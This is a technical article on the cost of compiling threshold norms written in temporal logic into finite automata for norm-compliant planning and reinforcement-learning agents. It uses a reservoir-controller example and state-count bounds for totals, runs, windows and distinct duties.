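# The cost of compiling threshold norms into automata

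## What it means to compile a threshold norm into an automaton

A threshold norm is a rule that keeps some quantity within a limit while an agent acts. The quantity may be a count (at most three late deliveries a month), a sum, the length of an unbroken run, or a comparison between two counts. A common way to make a planning or learning agent respect such a rule is to compile, or translate, it into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads events one at a time, and run this machine alongside a model of the agent's environment. Ordinary planning algorithms can then handle a rule about the whole past. Some norms need only a handful of states, others need more than any computer could store, and for certain norms no finite number is enough.

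Consider a controller for the pump of a small reservoir. Each morning it chooses how much water to send to the town. Each evening a gauge labels the day "low" or "not low", depending on whether the water stands under a mark. Four norms might bind this controller:

- **N1:** at most *k* low days in a season.
- **N2:** at most *k* low days in any *n* consecutive days.
- **N3:** low days never outnumber the other days so far.
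- **N4:** a discounted sum of shortfalls stays under a limit. If *x*ₜ is the depth by which the water misses the mark on day *t* (zero on a day that is not low) and γ is a number between 0 and 1, then *x*₀ + γ*x*₁ + γ²*x*₂ + … must stay under some bound *B*. The two-valued label is too coarse for this norm, so the gauge has to supply the shortfall itself.

In English the four look much alike. Their costs are very far apart.

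### Traces and formulas

A trace is the sequence of labelled steps that an agent's behaviour produces: here, a string of days such as "not low, low, not low, low". A norm divides the possible traces into those that satisfy it and those that break it. Before a machine can check the division, someone has to write the norm in a formal language, and the usual choice is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. An LTL formula starts from atomic propositions, statements that are true or false on each day. The reservoir needs only one, *low*. The formula combines them with "not", "and" and "or", and with four temporal operators:

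- *next* φ: φ holds tomorrow.
- φ *until* ψ: ψ holds today or on some later day, and φ holds on every day before that one.
- *eventually* φ: φ holds today or on some later day (short for "true until φ").
- *always* φ: φ holds today and on every later day (short for "not eventually not φ").

LTL describes infinite traces. Its variant LTLf has the same operators but describes finite traces, which suits a season that ends. The difference matters on the last day, when "next φ" is false for every φ because no day follows. On that day, "not next low" is therefore true, while "next not low" is false.

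N1 with *k* = 2 becomes `not eventually (low and next eventually (low and next eventually low))`. The part after `not` is true when there are at least three low days, and each `next` prevents the same day from being counted twice. N2 with *k* = 1 and *n* = 3 becomes `always not (low and (next low or next next low))`. LTLf has no numerals, so a limit of two is written as three nested copies of `low`.

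### The automaton for N1

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has a finite set of states, one of which is the start state, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and input. Some states are accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if it is in an accepting state when the trace ends. A nondeterministic finite automaton (NFA) may have several next states for the same state and input, and it accepts a trace if at least one of its runs on that trace ends in an accepting state. Every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

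For N1 with *k* = 2 the automaton looks like this:

```
          low         low         low
start → 0 ────→ 1 ────→ 2 ────→ violated
```

A day that is not low leaves the state unchanged. States 0, 1 and 2 are accepting, and they are live: from each of them the season can still end within the norm. The violated state is rejecting, and no day leads out of it. Here is a seven-day trace run through the machine:

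| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | not low | low | not low | low | not low | low | not low |
| State after the day | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | violated | violated |

Had the season ended on day 5, the automaton would have accepted. The third low day, on day 6, settles the matter for good.

### Why the planner needs the automaton's state

Planners usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set *S* of states, a set *A* of actions, the probability *Tr*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) that action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward for each transition. A labelling function *L* gives the propositions that are true in each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the simplest kind depends only on the current state. For the reservoir, that state might be the water level and the date.

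Suppose it is the last morning of the season. Pumping at full rate delivers 10 units of water and carries a 30% chance of a low day, while pumping at half rate delivers 6 units and carries no risk. Consider two seasons with the same water level this morning, one with no low days so far and the other with two. Under N1 with *k* = 2, full pumping cannot break the norm in the first season but has a 30% chance of breaking it in the second. A policy that sees only the level and date must act the same way in both. If it pumps at full rate, it risks breaking the norm in the second season, and if it pumps at half rate, it gives up 4 units unnecessarily in the first.

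De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2019) make the same observation about learning agents in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*. Without information on how far a temporal formula has progressed, the agent cannot act differently at different stages. Giving the planner the full history would fix this, but before the last day of a 90-day season there are 2⁸⁹ possible label histories, more than 10²⁶. For N1 with *k* = 2, the automaton replaces these histories with four values.

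The product construction makes those values available to the planner. Its states are pairs (*s*, *q*) of an environment state and an automaton state. Action *a* leads from (*s*, *q*) to (*s′*, *q′*) with probability *Tr*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) if δ(*q*, *L*(*s′*)) = *q′*, and with probability zero otherwise. The environment therefore moves as before, and the automaton updates by reading the label of each new state. With several norms, the product state includes one component for each automaton. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi showed in 2018 that each policy on the product corresponds to a policy over histories that earns the same rewards, and vice versa. Since a discounted MDP always has an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, the planner needs no record of the past beyond the product state.

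Planning under a compiled norm therefore takes three steps, which Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the standard approach for LTL:

1. *Formula to automaton.* A translation algorithm turns the formula into a deterministic machine, or one close to it. De Giacomo and colleagues warn in a footnote that the DFA may be doubly exponential in the size of the formula.
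2. *Automaton to product.* The state spaces multiply.
3. *Product to policy.* A planner or a learning algorithm searches the product for a policy that satisfies the norm with the highest probability, or that trades the norm off against other rewards.

A learning agent does not need to construct the product explicitly. In De Giacomo and colleagues' scheme, a separate process runs the automaton and gives its current state to the agent as an extra observed feature. The agent still has to learn what to do in each pair of environment and automaton states it encounters, so it needs more experience even where the automaton's states use no extra memory. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses the same pairing for reward machines, which are finite automata that output rewards as they read events.

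### The smallest automaton that a norm allows

A bad translation can produce a needlessly large automaton, so the size of any one automaton is weak evidence of how many states the norm requires. A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the late 1950s gives the minimum number.

Two histories are separable if some continuation, appended to both, produces one trace that satisfies the norm and one that breaks it. A deterministic automaton for the norm must be in different states after separable histories. If it reached the same state after both, it would also finish in the same state after the continuation and return the same verdict for both traces, which would be wrong for one of them.

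Conversely, histories that no continuation separates can share a state, so an automaton needs only one state for each group of inseparable histories. Adding the same day to two inseparable histories leaves them inseparable, so the transitions are well defined and the automaton is correct. The number of groups is the size of the smallest deterministic automaton.

For N1 with *k* = 2, histories with zero, one and two low days belong to different groups. Two further low days separate zero from one, since the totals become two and three. One further low day separates two from either of the others. A history with three low days has already broken the norm, so the empty continuation separates it from all of these. That makes four groups, so no encoding can use fewer than four states. N3 has infinitely many groups because the lead of good days over low ones can grow without limit, so it has no finite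 automaton.

The theorem gives a lower bound on the size of a deterministic automaton that tracks the norm's exact status after every history. A controller needs to know that status to use the slack that the norm leaves. The bound depends only on which traces the norm allows, so neither a better logic nor a better compiler can lower it. It does not apply to nondeterministic automata, which can be far smaller. It also does not measure how hard the norm is to obey. If half-rate pumping never causes a low day, a controller that always pumps at half rate satisfies N1 without a counter.

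### Restraining bolts, and whether LTL suits norms

Researchers compiled temporal formulas for MDPs before they applied the technique to norms. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) used LTL directly to represent moral and social norms in MDPs, and its authors knew of no earlier work that did. De Giacomo and colleagues introduced the restraining bolt in a 2018 preprint of their paper, naming it after a device in *Star Wars* that keeps droids obedient. The bolt is a set of LTLf formulas, each with a reward, over features of the world that the agent may be unable to observe. In one of their examples, which is close to N1, a robot at a cocktail party must serve every guest exactly one drink and one snack. The robot has no memory of who received what, so the bolt's automata keep that record.

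In another experiment, the agent played the video game Breakout and had to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. It observed only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt tracked the bricks. Agents learned to comply within training limits of five minutes or an hour, which the experimenters had set long enough to find a policy consistent with the rule. The results therefore show that the method works on small cases, but not how much more computation larger cases would need.

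Some researchers who use LTL doubt that it is a good language for norms. Neufeld (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, citing Governatori and Hashmi, calls LTL ideal for straightforward safety constraints but less well suited to legal or ethical norms. Neufeld and colleagues support part of this claim with a proof. Suppose an LTL formula meant "*p* is obligatory when *q*" and was true of exactly the traces that comply. Its negation would mean "*p* is not obligatory when *q*", which is a permission. No trace can violate a permission, so the negation would have to be true of every trace, including those on which the original formula is true, which is a contradiction.

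The proof rules out an LTL operator that behaves like "ought", but not a formula that merely describes the compliant traces, such as the formula for N1 above. Such formulas have trouble with duties that arise only after a breach. Suppose the town adds to N1 that the controller must ration water after a third low day. Any trace with a third low day already violates the first rule, so a formula that requires full compliance is false whether or not the controller rations water.

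Neufeld and colleagues ran into this problem in a game in which a merchant should avoid dangerous ground and, once on it, should hand its goods to the bandits. Their algorithm reduced the two rules to "never be in danger". Every way out of the merchant's home area crossed dangerous ground, so no journey could comply. When they dropped the first rule, the best path led through both dangerous areas.

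For thresholds the objection seems to me-

rit a narrower reading. Whether a season had three low days is a plain fact about the trace, and LTLf can state it. The difficulty lies in the clauses that surround a limit in real regulations: exceptions, priorities, and duties that follow a breach.

Later work keeps the automata but changes what they reward. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, found that rewarding an agent for compliance can backfire. A conditional norm counts as satisfied on every step on which nothing triggers it, so the agent collects rewards by delaying. In one small example with a discount factor of 0.9, the reward had to exceed about 103 to make the merchant comply and stay below about 60 to make it finish its journey, so no reward could do both. They therefore wrote formulas for violations and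 penalized those. This change adds no states, since swapping the accepting and rejecting states of a DFA for compliance produces one for violation.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026), in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, still hold that no LTLf formula faithfully models an obligation, and they use the same workaround. They also move the automaton out of its violated state after each penalty so that it can detect further breaches. For some kinds of obligation it returns to the start, and for others to the state it occupied just before the breach. On N1 with *k* = 2, returning to state 0 allows the controller two more low days without penalty, while returning to state 2 penalises every low day after the second.

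## From formula to deterministic automaton: where the two exponentials come from

Restraining bolts, whether they reward compliance or penalize breaches, run on DFAs that a program builds from LTLf formulas. The textbook translation first turns the formula into an NFA whose states are sets of outstanding obligations, then turns the NFA into a DFA whose states are sets of NFA states. Each step can increase the number of states exponentially, so the DFA can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula. Most formulas that people write produce far smaller DFAs. A plain total such as N1 also avoids the double exponential, and the construction shows why.

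### Step one: sets of obligations

Each temporal operator splits into a condition on today and an obligation that carries over to tomorrow:

- *next* φ carries φ over.
- *eventually* φ offers a choice: φ holds from today, or "eventually φ" carries over.
- *always* φ requires both: φ holds from today, and "always φ" carries over.
- φ *until* ψ offers a choice: ψ holds from today, or φ holds from today and "φ until ψ" carries over.

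Each state of the NFA is the set of obligations carried over so far. An "and" adds obligations to the set, while an "or" gives the NFA more than one possible next state. Since each obligation is a subformula, a formula with *n* subformulas gives an NFA with at most 2^n states, which is the first exponential.

Take the formula V = `eventually (low and next next low)`, which is true when two low days lie exactly two days apart. If a norm forbids this pattern, V describes its violations. The translation gives four states:

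| NFA state | Obligation | After a low day | After a day that is not low |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | V | A or B | A |
| B | next low | C | C |
| C | low | D | the run dies |
| D | none | D | D |

When the NFA reads a low day in state A, it can move to B, which makes this day the first of the pair, or stay in A, so that the pair can start on a later day. Only D is accepting, because a trace that ends in A, B or C leaves an obligation unmet.

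### Step two: sets of states

A planner cannot use this machine directly. The product needs one definite automaton state each evening, and whether A or B was the right choice depends on a day that has not come yet. The remedy is the subset construction, which Michael Rabin and Dana Scott published in 1959. It follows all the runs at once, and each state of the resulting DFA is the set of NFA states that some run could have reached. Starting from {A}, it gives:

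| DFA state | Last two days, older first | After a low day | After a day that is not low |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | not low, not low | {A, B} | {A} |
| {A, B} | not low, low | {A, B, C} | {A, C} |
| {A, C} | low, not low | pattern found | {A} |
| {A, B, C} | low, low | pattern found | {A, C} |

"Pattern found" stands for every set that contains D. These sets all accept whatever follows, so they merge into one state, and the DFA has five states. At the start of a season, the missing days count as not low. Swapping the accepting and rejecting states gives the automaton for the norm, in which "pattern found" becomes the violated state.

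An NFA that detects two low days exactly *d* days apart has *d* + 2 states. The equivalent DFA needs 2^d + 1, because it must record which of the last *d* days were low, and each of those low days could pair with a different later day. The difference is small at *d* = 2, where the NFA has 4 states and the DFA has 5, but at *d* = 30 the NFA has 32 states and the DFA has 1,073,741,825.

The norm itself, `always not (low and next next low)`, produces the same five states in a different way. Each low day adds a prohibition for the day after next, and up to two prohibitions can be in force at once. The day's label resolves the only "or" in the formula, so the obligation sets already form a deterministic automaton. The exponential in *d* therefore appears in the first step, and the second step adds no further exponential. A formula incurs both exponentials only if it accumulates large sets of obligations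 and also leaves open which of those sets will matter.

Both exponentials also appear in a one-step translation that rewrites the formula after each day. Sickert, Esparza and colleagues, in *Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata for Linear Temporal Logic*, call the rewriting rule the "after" function. Applied to `a or (b until c)`, it returns `b until c` if only *b* holds today, "true" if *a* or *c* holds, and "false" if nothing does. The automaton's state is the current formula, which always combines subformulas of the original using "and" and "or". With *n* subformulas, every state corresponds to a Boolean function of *n* variables, and there are 2^(2^n) such functions. The "and"s correspond to the obligation sets in the first step of the two-step translation, and the "or"s to the sets of sets in the second.

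### A norm that needs both exponentials

So far 2^(2^n) is only an upper limit, and a cleverer translation might always do better. The following norm shows that none can.

Suppose the town's water office gives each possible client an *n*-bit number. During the morning clients register, and the trace lists their numbers one after another. Then a marker closes the register, and the office serves one client, whose number ends the trace. The norm is: *serve only clients who registered earlier.*

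There are 2^n possible clients and therefore 2^(2^n) possible sets of registered clients. For each set, we can choose a morning in which exactly its members register. Given any two different sets, some client belongs to one but not the other. If the marker and this client's number are appended to both mornings, one of the resulting traces satisfies the norm and the other breaks it. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a deterministic automaton must then be in different states after the two mornings, so it needs at least 2^(2^n) states: 256 for *n* = 3, 65,536 for *n* = 4, and about 4.3 billion for *n* = 5.

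An NFA needs far fewer states. It picks one of the registered clients, stores that number, and compares it with the number after the marker, which takes a few hundred states for *n* = 5. It needs at least 2^n states, one for each client. For each client *x*, the NFA has an accepting run on the trace in which only *x* registers and the office then serves *x*. If the runs for two clients *x* and *y* were in the same state just before the marker, the NFA could follow the run for *x* up to the marker and the run for *y* after it. It would then accept a trace in which only *x* registered and the office served *y*, which violates the norm. Translating the norm into an NFA therefore requires one exponential increase in size, and making the automaton deterministic requires a second.

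It also shows what goes wrong if a planner uses the NFA anyway. Suppose four clients register and the office serves one of them at random. The norm is certain to hold. But the NFA has to pick its client before the marker, and a planner making that choice can be right at most one time in four, so it would report a 25% chance of compliance.

Monitoring the norm is trivial, even though the explicit automaton for *n* = 5 has 4.3 billion states. There are 32 possible clients, so a program can keep the register in 32 bits, one for each client. The automaton needs so many states because it must have a separate one for every possible content of the register.

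### How long the formula has to be

The lower bound needs a short formula, because the cost of compilation depends on the formula's length. The bound so far gives the number of states in terms of *n*, the number of bits. A formula that listed all 2^n clients would itself be exponentially long, so its automaton would be only singly exponential in the formula's length.

One can compare two numbers bit by bit: some registered number agrees with the served one in bit 1, in bit 2, and so on. If the only letters are 0 and 1, a formula has to reach the *i*-th bit through *i* nested `next` operators. Over all the bits these add up to a length proportional to *n*². For a formula of length ℓ this gives at least 2^(2^Ω(√ℓ)) states, the bound of Orna Kupferman and Moshe Vardi, where Ω(√ℓ) means "growing at least in proportion to √ℓ". Kupferman and Adin Rosenberg later removed the square root and proved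 2^(2^Ω(ℓ)), which matches the upper limit up to the constant in the exponent. One of their two families of formulas gives every bit position its own pair of letters, *a*ᵢ for 0 and *b*ᵢ for 1, so that no chain of `next` is necessary. The central clause, with # separating the numbers and $ as the marker, is:

`eventually (# and next (not # and (M until #)))`

Here M is true when the current letter occurs again after the marker. M has two short cases for each bit position, so its length is proportional to *n*. In the other family, the alphabet is fixed and each bit is preceded by its position, so the formula's length grows slightly faster than *n*.

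The printed versions of these formulas contained mistakes, which Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) corrected when they added the families to Spot, a widely used library for temporal logic and automata. The most serious mistake was in the fixed-alphabet family, whose central clause lacked the `next`. An `until` is satisfied immediately if its right-hand side is already true. Since the clause begins at a #, it required only that a # occur somewhere, not that the served number match an earlier one. Adding `next` was not enough, because two consecutive # signs would still satisfy the clause, and these infinite traces end in an unbroken run of them. The corrected clause therefore also includes `not #`. Even two specialists published a formula whose main condition was vacuous, so anyone who writes norms in LTL could make the same kind of mistake.

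With the corrected formulas, Tourneur and Duret-Lutz computed the smallest deterministic automata:

| *n* | 2^(2^n) | States, formula of linear length | States, fixed alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 19 |
| 2 | 16 | 82 | 147 |
| 3 | 256 | 2,240 | 6,206 |
| 4 | 65,536 | out of memory | out of memory |

The automata exceed 2^(2^n) because they must also check that the trace has the right format. For *n* = 3, the computation took 2.3 seconds for the first family and 55 seconds for the second. For *n* = 4, both ran out of memory.

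### Why a plain total escapes

N1 with *k* = 2 has the violation formula `eventually (low and next eventually (low and next eventually low))`. The first step turns it into an NFA with four states, numbered 3 to 0 by how many low days a run still has to count. On each low day, a run may count the day or skip it. Four states have 16 subsets, but the subset construction reaches only four of them: {3}, {3, 2}, {3, 2, 1} and {3, 2, 1, 0}. These sets are nested because a run that skips a low day falls behind one that counts it. The most advanced run determines the set, so the DFA needs to track only that run's position, which gives the number of low days so far.

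The registration norm has no such order. Having registered client 3 is neither ahead of nor behind having registered client 5, and either may matter later, so the automaton has to store the whole set of registered clients. The second exponential comes from storing sets of past possibilities when later events determine which member matters. A running total doesn't require that information. N2 is an intermediate case, since each low day leaves the window on its own date and the automaton has to store some information about when the low days fell.

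These bounds give the number of states in terms of the length of an LTLf formula, in which a limit of *k* takes *k* + 1 nested copies of `low`. The bounds would be different in a logic with numerals.

### What the translation tools achieve

In experiments, the automata tend to be much smaller than the worst case. *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Tabajara and Vardi, 2020) notes that determinising and minimising an NFA often makes it smaller. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (Bansal, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier measurements by Tabakov, Rozier and Vardi, in which the minimal DFAs for LTLf formulas tended to be orders of magnitude smaller than the NFAs that singly exponential translators produced. It adds that for many specifications from real applications, the minimal DFA is rarely more than singly exponential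 in size.

The measured NFAs can be larger than the smallest DFA for the same norm because translators output NFAs with many redundant states. The smallest NFA is never larger than the smallest DFA, since every DFA is also an NFA. Minimising a DFA with *n* states takes time proportional to *n* log *n*, while nobody knows an efficient way to minimise NFAs.

A formula with a small final automaton can still be hard to translate, because the intermediate automata may be much larger. *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) compares two tools and shows that the choice of method matters a great deal. MONA translates formulas of first-order and second-order logic into automata, working upwards from the smallest subformulas and minimising at every stage. Spot, at that time, converted the LTLf formula into an LTL formula, built an automaton for infinite traces, and trimmed this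 to a DFA. The test set contained 4,500 random conjunctions, each of one to ten formulas drawn from 20 basic cases, with variables chosen from a pool of 100 to 500. Each translation had a limit of 120 seconds. Spot could not handle conjunctions of more than four formulas, and MONA converted about twice as many cases as Spot for each size of the variable pool. Translations that exceeded the limit ran out of memory when given more time.

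Both tools return the minimal DFA and differ only in how they construct it. Long conjunctions are also hard because the sizes of the conjuncts' automata roughly multiply when the conjuncts share few variables. Ten automata with four states each can combine into one with about a million states. This growth has little to do with the second exponential.

Bansal and colleagues designed their tool, Lisa, for conjunctions. It builds a minimal DFA for each conjunct, then repeatedly combines the two smallest automata and minimises the result. When the automata grow too large (for most of the benchmarks, when the smaller of the two has more than 800 states or their product could have more than 2,500), Lisa stops listing states. It encodes them in bits instead, so that a million states take 20 variables, and from then on it no longer minimises. The experimenters ran it on 454 formulas, most of them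 random conjunctions and the rest descriptions of binary counters and of the game Nim, with one hour and 8 GB of memory for each. They compared it with a MONA-based method and with a version of Lisa that lists states throughout:

| Size of the smallest DFA | Solved with MONA | Solved by Lisa, states listed | Solved by Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 states or more | 48 | 60 | 74 |
| 100,000 or more | 8 | 16 | 26 |
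| 500,000 or more | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| All formulas | 307 | 338 | 372 |

For 21 formulas that only Lisa solved, nobody knows the size of the smallest DFA, because a minimisation program failed to find it in 24 hours with 190 GB. Encoding the states in bits from the beginning worked badly on the larger counter formulas. Combining automata without minimising the result left superfluous states, which multiplied with each combination until even the compact encoding became too large.

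*Engineering an LTLf synthesis tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that translates LTLf directly into a DFA and searches for a controller while it is still building the automaton. The program stores the DFA's transitions as decision diagrams, which are graphs that test one proposition at a time and can share their common parts. Duret-Lutz and colleagues report that it outperforms existing tools on their own benchmark suite.

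*Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to obligation formulas, a class of LTL formulas for infinite traces. "Obligation" is a technical term here, with no moral sense. An obligation formula uses "and", "or" and "not" to combine conditions that a finite history can refute and conditions that a finite history can confirm. N1, N2 and Kupferman and Rosenberg's formulas belong to this class, as do 40 of the 55 patterns in a standard catalogue of specifications and at least 262 of 959 formulas from an annual competition for synthesis tools. The translation yields the smallest deterministic automaton for these formulas, and the experiments showed large gains in speed. The diagrams compress the transitions, but each state has its own entry, so the registration norm with *n* = 5 still needs 4.3 billion entries.

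*Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) shows how often translation fails with current tools. Its experiments used Spot on competition formulas and covered 1,145 specifications, with a limit of 300 seconds. Building the automata used up the time in 30 cases, or 2.6%. Depending on the synthesis method, 85 to 140 specifications remained unsolved, so most failures came after translation. The result makes translation look somewhat easier than it is, because the experiment used only specifications that split into conjuncts and translated each conjunct separately. None of these studies was designed to test threshold norms, and their averages are a poor guide to how a particular norm will fare.

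### Postponing the choice: limit-deterministic automata

For norms over infinite traces, planners don't need a fully deterministic automaton. A Büchi automaton reads an infinite trace and accepts if some run takes accepting transitions infinitely often. It is limit-deterministic if it can be split into two parts. The first may be nondeterministic and has no accepting transitions. The second is deterministic, and no run leaves it. *From linear temporal logic and limit-deterministic Büchi automata to deterministic parity automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2022) gives the example `(eventually always a) or (eventually always b)`. No deterministic Büchi automaton recognises this property. A limit-deterministic one waits in its first part, then jumps to one of two components of the second part, which check that *a* or *b* respectively holds from then on.

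In the construction of Sickert and colleagues, the first part of the automaton applies the "after" function, so it is deterministic except for the jumps. Each jump fixes a guess about which "always" subformulas hold from then on. When the automaton runs alongside an MDP, the planner can choose when to jump, and the usual algorithm still finds the correct maximum probability of satisfying the formula.

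This correctness depends on the first part of the automaton. The small NFA for the registration norm, once it reads infinite traces, is also limit-deterministic, because it picks a client and is deterministic afterwards. A planner using it would still arrive at the false 25%. Sickert and colleagues point out that limit-deterministic automata do not suffice in general for computing probabilities in MDPs. Their construction is exact because it tracks the complete formula until the jump, which for the registration norm means tracking the complete register.

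The worst case also stays doubly exponential. Sickert and colleagues exhibit a family of formulas for which even the smallest limit-deterministic automaton is that large. Limit-determinism does reduce the size for some formulas with deeply nested operators. Formulas without an `until` inside an `always` have a singly exponential translation, although fully deterministic automata for them can still be doubly exponential. If the environment is adversarial rather than random, limit-determinism is too weak, and Esparza and colleagues have to convert the automaton into a fully deterministic one. The conversion would otherwise add a further exponential, but they keep the total at two by reusing the formulas attached to the states. None of this helps with a reservoir season that ends after 90 days, because the planner needs an ordinary DFA.

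### Norms about the past

The second way to avoid the blowup is to write norms that refer only to the current day and earlier ones. Past-time LTL replaces the future operators with *yesterday* φ, *once* φ (φ holds today or held on some earlier day) and φ *since* ψ (ψ holds today or held on some earlier day, and φ has held on every day after that one). The formula is evaluated on the last day of the trace.

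Today's label and yesterday's truth values determine today's truth value for every subformula of a past-time formula. For example, "once φ" is true today if φ is true today or "once φ" was true yesterday. "φ since ψ" is true today if ψ is true today, or if φ is true today and "φ since ψ" was true yesterday. A deterministic automaton can therefore use the list of truth values as its state. For *m* subformulas there are at most 2^m lists, so the automaton needs at most 2^m states plus a start state, which is only one exponential. Synthesis, the task of constructing a controller that satisfies a formula whatever the environment does, also saves an exponential. *A General Automata Model for First-Order Temporal Logics (Extended Version)* (2024) reports, citing Artale and colleagues, that synthesis takes singly exponential time for past-time formulas and doubly exponential time for LTL.

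Reading traces backwards also explains why ordinary LTLf has a second exponential. Read from the last day to the first, an LTLf formula becomes a past-time formula, so the reversed traces have a singly exponential DFA. Reversing that DFA's arrows restores the original order of the days, but two arrows with the same label may now leave one state, and removing this nondeterminism adds the second exponential. In *First-Order vs. Second-Order Encodings for LTLf-to-Automata Translation*, Zhu, Pu and Vardi (2019) tried to use this idea to speed up compilation by building the reversed automaton first and describing it to MONA in second-order logic, but the plain first-order encoding of the original formula performed better.

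Past-time logic cannot shrink the automaton that a norm requires either. The registration norm needs at least 2^(2^n) states, whatever language it is written in, and a past-time formula with *m* subformulas yields about 2^m at most. Every past-time formula for this norm must therefore have at least 2^n subformulas. For *n* = 20 that is more than a million, whereas an LTLf formula with a few hundred symbols is enough. With past-time logic, one of the two exponentials appears in the size of the formula, where the norm's author can see it before compiling.

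The direction makes no difference for N1. With *k* = 2, the past-time version is `not once (low and yesterday once (low and yesterday once low))`, which is as long as the original and compiles to the same four states.

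## How many states a bounded threshold needs

N1 avoids the second exponential, the registration norm does not, and N2 falls in between. The Myhill–Nerode theorem determines exactly where N2 falls. The table gives the number of states in the smallest deterministic automaton for N1, N2 and two other common kinds of threshold. "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* items out of *n*. Each count includes one state for a settled verdict, which is violated for the limits and permanently satisfied for the duties.

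| Norm | States | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At most *k* low days in total (N1) | *k* + 2 | *k* = 10: 12 |
| At most *d* low days in a row | *d* + 2 | *d* = 10: 12 |
| At least *m* of *n* distinct duties done | one for each set of fewer than *m* duties, plus 1 | *m* = 10, *n* = 20: 431,911 |
| At most *k* low days in any *n* consecutive days (N2) | (*n* choose *k*) + 1 | *k* = 10, *n* = 30: 30,045,016 |

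### Totals, runs and duties

The argument that gave four states for *k* = 2 works for any limit on a total. Given two different counts from 0 to *k*, some number of further low days would exceed the limit from the higher count but not from the lower, so each count needs its own state. With the violated state, the automaton needs *k* + 2 states.

A limit on runs has almost the same automaton as a limit on totals. The states are the possible lengths of the current run, from 0 to *d*, and a day that is not low leads from any state back to 0. The argument for totals still applies if the additional low days follow without a break. For example, a rule that the reservoir may not stay low for more than two days in a row needs four states.

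Totals of amounts work like totals of days, as long as the amounts are whole numbers. If the total shortfall must stay within *B* units, the automaton needs *B* + 2 states. The number of states therefore depends on the unit. A limit of 5 metres takes 502 states if the gauge measures in centimetres and 5,002 if it measures in millimetres.

Duties need many more states when they have to be distinct. Suppose the reservoir has *n* = 20 valves and the operator must inspect at least *m* = 10 of them during the season. Inspecting the same valve twice counts once, so the automaton has to store which valves the operator has already inspected. Let *A* and *B* be two different sets of fewer than *m* inspected valves, with *A* no larger than *B*. Some valve *x* is then in *B* but not in *A*. Suppose the operator next inspects the valves in *A* and enough others, but not *x*, to make *m* − 1 different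 valves. An operator who started with *A* is then one valve short, while one who started with *B* has also inspected *x* and has done enough. Each set of fewer than *m* valves therefore needs its own state. There are 431,910 such sets, and one more state covers all histories in which the operator has already done enough. Requiring all 20 inspections would take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 states.

The proof relies on repeated inspections of the same valve. If a valve leaves the work list once inspected, repeats cannot occur, and a plain count with 11 states gives the right verdict on every trace that can arise. It is worth checking whether repeats can occur before compiling a norm about distinct duties.

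### Windows

Under N2 the automaton has to store how long ago the recent low days occurred. Let the day that has just ended have age 1, the day before it age 2, and so on. A low day of age *a* can fall in the same *n*-day window as any of the next *n* − *a* days, but not as any later day.

The automaton can discard some low days before they leave the window. A window that contains the *i*-th most recent low day and breaks the norm needs *k* + 1 low days, of which at most *i* have already happened. The rest need at least *k* + 1 − *i* more days. If fewer days remain before this low day leaves the window, it can no longer contribute to a violation. The automaton therefore stores its age only while the age is at most *n* − *k* − 1 + *i*.

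For *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, this means that the automaton keeps the most recent low day up to age 2 and the one before it up to age 3. There are six live states:

| Ages kept | After a low day | After a day that is not low |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 3 | none |
| 1, 2 | violated | 2, 3 |
| 1, 3 | violated | 2 |
| 2, 3 | violated | none |

In the third row, a day that is not low would raise the low day's age from 2 to 3. The automaton drops that low day because a violation would need two more low days, and only one more day will share a window with it.

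We can count the states for any *n* and *k* by replacing each missing *i*-th age with *n* − *k* + *i*, the first value at which the automaton would have dropped it. In the example, "none" becomes {3, 4}, "1" becomes {1, 4} and "2" becomes {2, 4}. Every live state is now a set of *k* numbers between 1 and *n*, and each such set comes from exactly one live state, so there are *n* choose *k* live states.

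No smaller automaton works. If two sets differ, there is a position *i* at which the *i*-th most recent low day has age *a* in one set, which we call the first, and a greater age in the second. Suppose that after some days that are not low, *k* + 1 − *i* low days follow in a row, the last of them *n* − *a* days from now. On that last day, the window after the first history contains *i* old low days and all the new ones, a total of *k* + 1, which breaks the norm. The window after the second history contains at most *i* − 1 old low days, so its total is at most *k*. For each day earlier, that window could have contained one more old low day, but it also contained one fewer new one, so the second history never breaks the norm. With *n* = 4 and *k* = 2, the continuation "not low, low, low" separates "1" from "2".

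A window of 30 days with a limit of 3 needs 4,060 live states, and a limit of 10 needs 30,045,015. The forgetting rule reduces these numbers only a little. An automaton that stored the positions of all low days in the last 29 days would need 36,519,556 live states for the limit of 10.

The automaton needs the most states when the limit is near half the window, and far fewer when the limit is very strict or very loose. For a 30-day window, the peak is at a limit of 15 low days, which takes 155,117,520 live states. A limit of 20 takes exactly as many states as a limit of 10, because choosing 20 items out of 30 is the same as choosing the 10 to leave out. A limit of 29 only forbids a run of 30 low days, so it takes 30 live states, the same as the run automaton with *d* = 29.

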